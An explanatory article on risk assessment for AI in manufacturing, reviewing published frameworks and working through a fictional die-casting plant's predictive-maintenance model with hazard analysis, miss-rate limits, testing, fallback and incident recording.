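In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected 16 AI risk assessment frameworks in November 2022. Eleven were for any sector, three for public bodies, one for products used by children and one for British healthcare. None was for manufacturing, and Xia and colleagues thought it was unclear how well any of them worked. More specific proposals have appeared since.

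The guidance on AI in OT that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is the most complete. It has four principles: understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. A table lists ten risks, including drift, alarm errors and loss of skill, with their effects and the relevant sections on mitigation. It describes the effects in phrases such as "functional safety risks" and "reduced system availability", but doesn't say how they could lead to injuries. CISA also rightly tells operators to add the AI's new failure states to their existing safety procedures, but gives no method for finding those states.

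CISA wants senior leaders, experts in OT, IT and AI, cybersecurity teams and any AI vendors involved to take part in governance, but it does not list a process-safety engineer or the technicians who maintain the machines. This may reflect who helped write the guidance, since most of the companies CISA thanks sell network or security products. In the guidance's fictional generator example, the only safety or security requirement with a number limits network traffic to 80% of bandwidth.

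*AI Governance*, from the Manufacturing Technology Centre (MTC), a British research organisation, sorts risks into three tiers: generic, categoric and use-case specific. Generic risks presumably apply to any AI, categoric risks to a type such as language models, and use-case risks to one task. This saves work, because a plant can reuse the first two tiers for each new tool. But the risks that lead to injury are nearly always in the third tier, and MTC demonstrates its method on ChatGPT, which has no moving parts that could injure a worker. MTC's *Trustworthy AI Framework* (2024) reviews the available standards and concludes that developers struggle to extract relevant guidance from them. MTC supplies its own detailed framework only on request.

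The risk-management company DNV comes closest to a safety engineer's view. Its *Painting the AI Risk Picture* argues that poor data or a lack of robustness doesn't harm anyone directly, so an assessment has to trace these weaknesses to their consequences in a particular system. Its *State of the art for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2024), written for Norway's offshore safety regulator, focuses on uses that could contribute to a major accident and includes an example of predictive maintenance on drilling platforms.

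NIST offers little further guidance so far. The critical-infrastructure profile that Sheh and Stanley announced is still a plan. The draft of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) was open for comment until 30 November, but the changes NIST announced do not include AI.

| Proposal | Most useful part | What a plant must add | Trial in a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | List of risks, fallback, vendor duties | Routes to injury, limits on missed detections | None reported |
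| Manufacturing Technology Centre | Three tiers that avoid repeated work | Physical hazards | None reported; case study on ChatGPT |
| DNV | Tracing weaknesses to consequences | Numbers for each hazard | Cites industrial projects, without results |
| Sheh and Stanley | Planned attention to fail-safe operation | The method itself | Not yet possible |

The procedure below combines these proposals with methods that safety engineers used long before machine learning. The plant used as an example is fictional, and its numbers are invented.

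### The die-casting plant

The plant has 12 machines that cast aluminium gearbox covers. On each machine, a ladle pours metal at about 680°C into a sleeve, and a hydraulic piston drives it into a steel mould, called a die. Hydraulic cylinders hold the die shut. The hydraulic oil is under high pressure and can burn.

Every week a technician spends 20 minutes on each machine examining the hoses and the valve that keeps the die locked, and another 30 minutes testing the pump. Across all the machines, these checks take 520 hours a year. The plant has bought a model that predicts hydraulic failures from pressure, oil temperature and pump vibration, and the vendor reports a recall of 92%. The maintenance manager wants to do all the checks every four weeks instead, which would save 390 hours a year.

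### Listing the models and what people do with them

Chambers and colleagues found that some firms do not know what kind of AI they have bought, so the assessment starts with an inventory. CISA advises operators to list every AI component and every component that relies on one.

Purchasing records will miss some models because machine builders include them in larger products. A plant should therefore ask each supplier whether any function has settings that software fitted to data, and whether those settings can change after delivery. The die-casting plant knew about three models: the hydraulic model, an X-ray inspection system and a chatbot. Its newest machine has a fourth, a learned function that adjusts pump pressure to save energy. This function can affect the hydraulic model, which uses pump pressure as an input and was not trained on machines where that pressure varies.

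For each model, the plant then records what the model can change, who acts on its output and what they will stop doing because of it. The hydraulic model affects safety mainly because a planner will use its scores to cancel 39 of the 52 yearly checks on each machine. A ranking based only on autonomy would still put it in the lowest class, together with the chatbot, because it sends no commands to any machine.

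### Tracing outputs to injuries

The team considers what happens when an output is wrong, late or missing.

| Output | Example | Possible injury |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong: no warning | A pump with failing seals gets a healthy score | The pump stops with hot metal in the sleeve, and a worker is burned while clearing it |
| Wrong: false alarm | A sound pump gets a failing score | A technician opens a pressurised system unnecessarily |
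| Late | The warning comes two days before the failure, but a new pump takes a week to arrive | The same burn as for no warning |
| Missing | The data link fails and the last healthy scores stay on the screen | All 12 machines lose their warnings at once |

A table like this depends on what the team happens to think of. Three established methods make the search more systematic, and a team tends to find different problems with each.

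In a **failure-mode and effects analysis (FMEA)**, a team asks how each part of the equipment can fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. At the die-casting plant, for example, the oil-pressure sensor might stick at a normal reading. The model would then keep receiving normal readings even if the pressure fell. The same sensor also triggers the low-pressure cut-out, which stops the pump and shuts off the stored oil when a hose bursts, so one stuck sensor could disable both the model's warning and the cut-out. FMEA is good at finding such faults, but it can miss accidents in which every part works.

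**A hazard and operability study (HAZOP)** starts from the process. A team takes each section of the plant and combines guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "late", with quantities such as flow and pressure. "Less pressure" in the locking cylinders during injection means the die can open slightly and spray molten metal. A leaking valve could cut the locking pressure by 30% for the two seconds of each injection. The model would probably give no warning, because it uses one-minute averages, which would fall by only 1%. The machine's interlock would not catch the drop either, because it checks the pressure only before injection starts.

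**System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)**, developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines decisions as well as equipment. The team diagrams who or what controls each activity and what information they receive. It then asks whether each action could be dangerous if someone omits it, takes it in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. For example, a maintenance planner may be able to cancel a weekly hydraulics check when a screen shows a green light labelled "hydraulics healthy". The model's score behind that light covers only pumps and valves, and a hose rubbing against a bracket can wear almost through without changing the pressure, temperature or vibration. The planner would cancel the hose inspection in good faith, with the model and every sensor working as designed.

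DNV warns that many traditional risk-management methods do not suit AI, while *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) proposes adapting traditional methods to AI-driven systems. The die-casting findings suggest that both are partly right. A team can find out what a missed warning would do without knowing how the model works internally. But none of the three methods can estimate how often the model will miss a fault, and engineers have no table of failure rates for learned models as they do for valves, so they have to get that rate from tests.

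Some firms in the survey by Chambers and colleagues use generative AI to help with HAZOP studies. It could suggest deviations the team has overlooked, but it will miss hazards specific to the plant, such as a hose rubbing against a bracket, unless someone has inspected the equipment.

### When a model counts as protection

The next step is to list the protection that works without the model. For a burst hose, this is the low-pressure cut-out and a fence that keeps most people out of range. The plant might also want to count the model, since it can give warning of some leaks. Process engineers use layer of protection analysis to decide whether a protection counts. Under its usual rules, a layer must work at least nine times in ten when needed, be independent of whatever started the problem and of the other layers, and be testable.

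An advisory model rarely meets even the first condition. Suppose the model detects 95% of leaking hose couplings, the planner acts on 95% of the warnings, and the technician finishes 95% of the repairs in time. Only about 86% of the leaking couplings are then repaired in time.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose the plant raised the chain's success rate to 90% and counted it alongside the cut-out, which fails on one demand in 100. If the two were independent, both would fail on one demand in 1,000. But if half of the cut-out's failures come from the pressure sensor sticking at a normal reading, the model also misses the leak in those cases, and both fail on at least one demand in 200, which is at least five times the calculated rate.

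Shared data can also disqualify a model as an independent layer of protection, for example when a plant counts both the model and the inspectors whose records it learned from. A model cannot count as protection against its own errors, so a setpoint optimiser that pushes a reactor towards its trip cannot be one of the layers that prevent the resulting accident.

A model could count as a protective layer if it used its own sensors, triggered a defined action in time and had passed a test on that particular fault. Even then, a learned model outside the safety system should get credit for at most a tenfold reduction in risk, the limit that IEC 61511, the process industry's functional-safety standard, sets for a protective layer in the ordinary control system. The die-casting plant gives its model no credit as a layer but can still use the warnings to plan repairs.

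### Limits on missed faults

A single recall figure for the whole model is of little use, because a missed hose is far more dangerous than a missed pump. The plant should set a limit for each hazard:

largest acceptable share of missed faults = tolerable injuries a year ÷ (faults a year × chance that a missed fault injures someone)

| | Worn hose | Worn pump |
|---|---|---|
| Worst likely injury | Death or severe burns in an oil fire | A burn that keeps someone off work |
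| Tolerable frequency | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 100 years |
| Faults a year, all machines | 6 | 10 |
| Chance that a missed fault injures someone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Largest acceptable share missed | 1.7% | 5% |

The 1 in 1,000 chance for the hose is based on the assumptions that the cut-out fails in 1 of every 100 bursts and that someone is within range in 1 of every 10 of those failures.

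The inspection interval determines how many chances a technician has to find a fault before it causes a failure. Suppose wear on a hose is visible for four weeks before it bursts, and each inspection finds it 70% of the time. Weekly inspections give four chances, and all four miss the wear 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). For the pump, suppose wear is measurable for eight weeks and each test finds it 60% of the time.

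| Interval | Hoses missed (limit 1.7%) | Pumps missed by tests alone (limit 5%) | Pumps missed by tests and a model with 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.8% | 0.07% | 0.007% |
| 2 weeks | 9% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 weeks | 30% | 16% | 1.6% |

Inspecting the hoses only every four weeks would raise bursts from about one every 20 years to nearly two a year. A severe injury would be expected about once every 560 years, far more often than the limit allows. The model cannot compensate for less frequent inspections because it does not detect external wear.

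The pump results are more encouraging. Tests every two weeks meet the limit without the model. Tests every four weeks miss 16% of faults, so they meet the limit only with the model's help. A fairly poor model is enough, because it can miss up to 31% of those faults before the total missed exceeds 5%.

These calculations assume that each inspection has an independent chance of finding a worn hose, which is optimistic. If one hose in 50 runs behind a panel where nobody can see it, at least 2% of worn hoses go undetected however often the plant inspects, and even the weekly routine exceeds its limit. The plant should replace hidden hoses at a fixed age, whatever it decides about the model.

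### Testing under plant conditions

CISA recommends testing first on test equipment, then on realistic systems that are not in production, and only then in live operation. Foley & Lardner's *Five Steps Every Manufacturer and Supply Chain Manager Should Take* (2026), a law firm's guide, also recommends digital twins, which are simulations of the plant. A simulation would help the die-casting plant check the software, but it would not show whether the model can detect a worn pump next to a furnace.

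The plant can replay the historian's readings from before past pump failures through the model, provided the vendor did not train on them. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses no more than 31% of pump faults, the plant needs eight faults with no misses, or 14 with one. This is feasible because the pump tests continue and the model has to provide only part of the risk reduction. If the plant had relied on the model alone to meet the hose limit, it would have needed 179 hose faults without a miss, or about 30 years of records.

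Weekly tests caught most worn pumps early, so the old readings end before the signs of wear were strongest. If a model passes a test on these readings, it has done well on difficult cases, but a failure is harder to interpret. The plant can get clearer results by running a machine without metal and opening a bypass valve to imitate a leaking pump. It should also unplug the data link and check that the screen stops showing green.

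### Fallback, changes and the right to stop

Each entry needs to state when to stop using the model and what safe arrangement to return to. For the pumps, that arrangement is a test every two weeks, because it meets the limit without the model. The planner returns to this schedule if the model has sent nothing for 24 hours or if a technician finds a pump fault that the model missed.

A fallback also needs people. Testing every two weeks takes 156 hours a year, twice as long as testing every four weeks, so the plant cannot give all the saved hours to other work. Plants may overestimate their readiness. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to an industry coalition's report described in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026). The survey covered whole operations, not a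 single model, but the same shortage of practised staff would affect both.

The entry should also list the changes that require a new assessment, which here include a new oil, pump or hose supplier, a higher injection pressure, a replaced sensor and any new version of the model. Purchasing staff need this list more than the engineers do, as the forging plant's new steel showed.

Any technician should be able to restore weekly checks on a machine immediately, without proving that the model is wrong, but lengthening the time between checks should require the agreement of both the maintenance manager and the safety engineer.

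### Recording incidents and near misses

If the plant meets its hose limit, it should expect a severe injury once in 10,000 years, so it cannot use injuries to check whether the assessment was right. Near misses are far more frequent. The most informative near miss here is any hydraulic fault that someone finds while the model rates the machine healthy.

For each of these, the plant should record the model's version, inputs and score, what people did in response, and which protection prevented an injury. CISA already recommends logging inputs and outputs. Without these details, the plant would record a fire that began with a cancelled inspection as "hose failure", and nobody could later count it as an accident involving AI.

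British employers must report certain injuries and dangerous occurrences. HSE plans to consult in 2026/27 on changing the reporting regulations and on what people want from a digital reporting service, but it has not said whether the form will include questions about AI. HSE also has a database of industrial AI uses that its inspectors can search. Adding near misses to it would help other plants that use the same model, although companies might report less if they feared enforcement. For AI-related cyber incidents, CISA points operators to a voluntary information-sharing scheme.

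### Which steps rest on evidence

The steps do not all have equally strong support.

| Step | Evidence | Engineering judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Survey answers show that some users do not know what AI they have | How far to search inside purchased equipment |
| Tracing outputs to injuries | Long use of FMEA and HAZOP in industry | Whether the team has found every route |
| Independent protection | Wiring diagrams and fault records can reveal shared parts | How much misses overlap |
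| Limits | Plant records give the number of faults | The tolerable injury rate and the chance of injury |
| Testing | Statistics give the range of recall that fits the results | Whether past faults resemble future ones |
| Fallback and human checks | Experiments show that people often miss a model's errors | How long a particular crew needs |
| Incident reporting | Little evidence that is specific to factory AI | What to record |

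The least certain number in the die-casting case is the chance that a missed hose fault injures someone. Few plants could say whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 300. At 1 in 300, the limit would be 0.5%, and even weekly inspections would not meet it. A plant should repeat the calculation with a pessimistic value to see whether the decision changes. Here, the pessimistic value strengthens the argument against inspecting hoses less often and also suggests that the plant should fit shields around them.

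### A shorter form for low-authority tools

Most AI tools in a factory do not need all this. Nebraska MEP's *AI Security and Safety for Manufacturers*, advice from a university programme, tells small shops that they will not apply every part of NIST's framework. The difficulty is deciding which tools qualify for less scrutiny. A suitable test is whether anyone will change a machine setting, skip a check or alter a working method because of the tool's output. If nobody will, half a page is enough:

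- the tool, its supplier and its version
- who uses it, and for what
- the worst result if someone believes a wrong answer
- uses that the plant forbids
- who reviews the entry, and when.

The die-casting plant's chatbot drafts and translates shift notices. Its worst likely error is a mistranslated safety notice, so a bilingual supervisor checks translated safety notices before anyone posts them. The plant forbids staff to use the chatbot for instructions on isolating machines. If a technician starts asking it how to drain an accumulator, the chatbot no longer qualifies for the short form of the risk assessment.

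### Cost, expertise and paperwork

A team of four might spend two days on the full assessment, or 64 person-hours. The only change that depends on the model is testing the pumps every four weeks instead of every two, which saves 78 hours a year. The assessment would use up most of that saving in the first year. This is a fair objection to assessing every tool so thoroughly, but here it is also a reason to question buying the model. CISA tells operators to ask first whether an established method would meet the need. If the model's main value is to avoid breakdowns, the plant can use it for that without changing the inspections, and would then need a much smaller assessment.

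**Expertise.** Small firms have less experience with AI. According to 2022 figures cited in *Trustworthy, responsible and ethical artificial intelligence in manufacturing and supply chains*, 15% of small British companies had adopted at least one AI technology, compared with 68% of large ones. Respondents to the survey by Chambers and colleagues also often mentioned a shortage of skilled staff. But in the die-casting case, the technician already knew the decisive finding, that the hose rubs against a bracket. Small firms usually lack someone to run the study and do the statistics. An insurer, a trade association or the machine's builder may be able to help. A firm that can find nobody can still safely use the model's warnings in addition to all its existing checks.

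The most serious objection is that a plant can complete a form without making any machine safer, and AI makes this easier. Many firms in the British survey already draft safety documents with AI, so some plants may soon have a language model write the risk assessment for another model. Fewer forms would help. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* advises teams to build on existing governance structures, and a plant can likewise add its models to its existing risk register. A supervisor can also ask what the assessment changed on the shop floor. The die-casting assessment leads to a new sensor, a corrected screen label and a different inspection schedule. If the entry for a model that significantly affects safety changes nothing, someone should check whether the team went to look at the machine.

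### The register entry and decision

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Hydraulic failure model, version 3.1, on all 12 die-casting machines |
| Authority | Advises; the planner uses its scores to schedule pump tests |
| Does not detect | External hose wear; brief loss of locking pressure |
| Main hazards | Oil fire; molten metal sprayed from the die; burns while clearing a stopped machine |
| Wrong, late or missing output | Missed pump fault; warning too late to get parts; old scores left on the screen |
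| Independent protection | Low-pressure cut-out, fence; the model does not count as a layer |
| Limits on missed faults | Hoses 1.7%; pumps 5% |
| Test required | At least 14 past pump faults with no more than one miss; bypass-valve test; data link unplugged |
| Fallback | Pump tests every two weeks after 24 hours without scores or after any missed pump fault |
| Triggers for a new assessment | New oil, pump, hose, sensor, injection pressure or model version |
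| Right to stop | Any technician can restore weekly checks |
| Near misses to record | Any hydraulic fault on a machine rated healthy |
| Actions | Separate sensor for the model; locking pressure monitored throughout injection; label changed to "pumps and valves only"; hidden hoses replaced by age |
| Owner and review | Safety engineer; after six months, then yearly |

The plant rejects the proposal to do all checks every four weeks. Hose and locking-valve inspections stay weekly because the model cannot detect the faults that make them necessary, and inspecting every four weeks would miss nearly a third of worn hoses. They stay weekly even after the plant installs the new sensor and the locking-pressure monitor.

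The plant immediately starts testing pumps every two weeks. This saves 156 hours a year and does not rely on the model, so the plant could have done it before the purchase. If the model passes its test, the plant tests the pumps on three machines every four weeks for six months. The other machines follow if the technicians find no pump fault that the model missed. The newest machine stays at two weeks because its learned pressure control changes the readings the hydraulic model depends on.

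With every machine but the newest on a four-week interval, the plant would save about 228 of the 390 hours the manager wanted to save. Extending the interval from two weeks to four also assumes that the model and the technicians mostly miss different pump faults. This is plausible because the technician measures leakage by hand while the model uses vibration and temperature, but the plant has not shown it. If they missed exactly the same faults, burns from clearing stopped machines would occur about once in 30 years instead of once in 100. The safety engineer accepts that uncertainty for a six-month trial on three machines, but would not accept it for the hoses, where the same mistake could kill someone.
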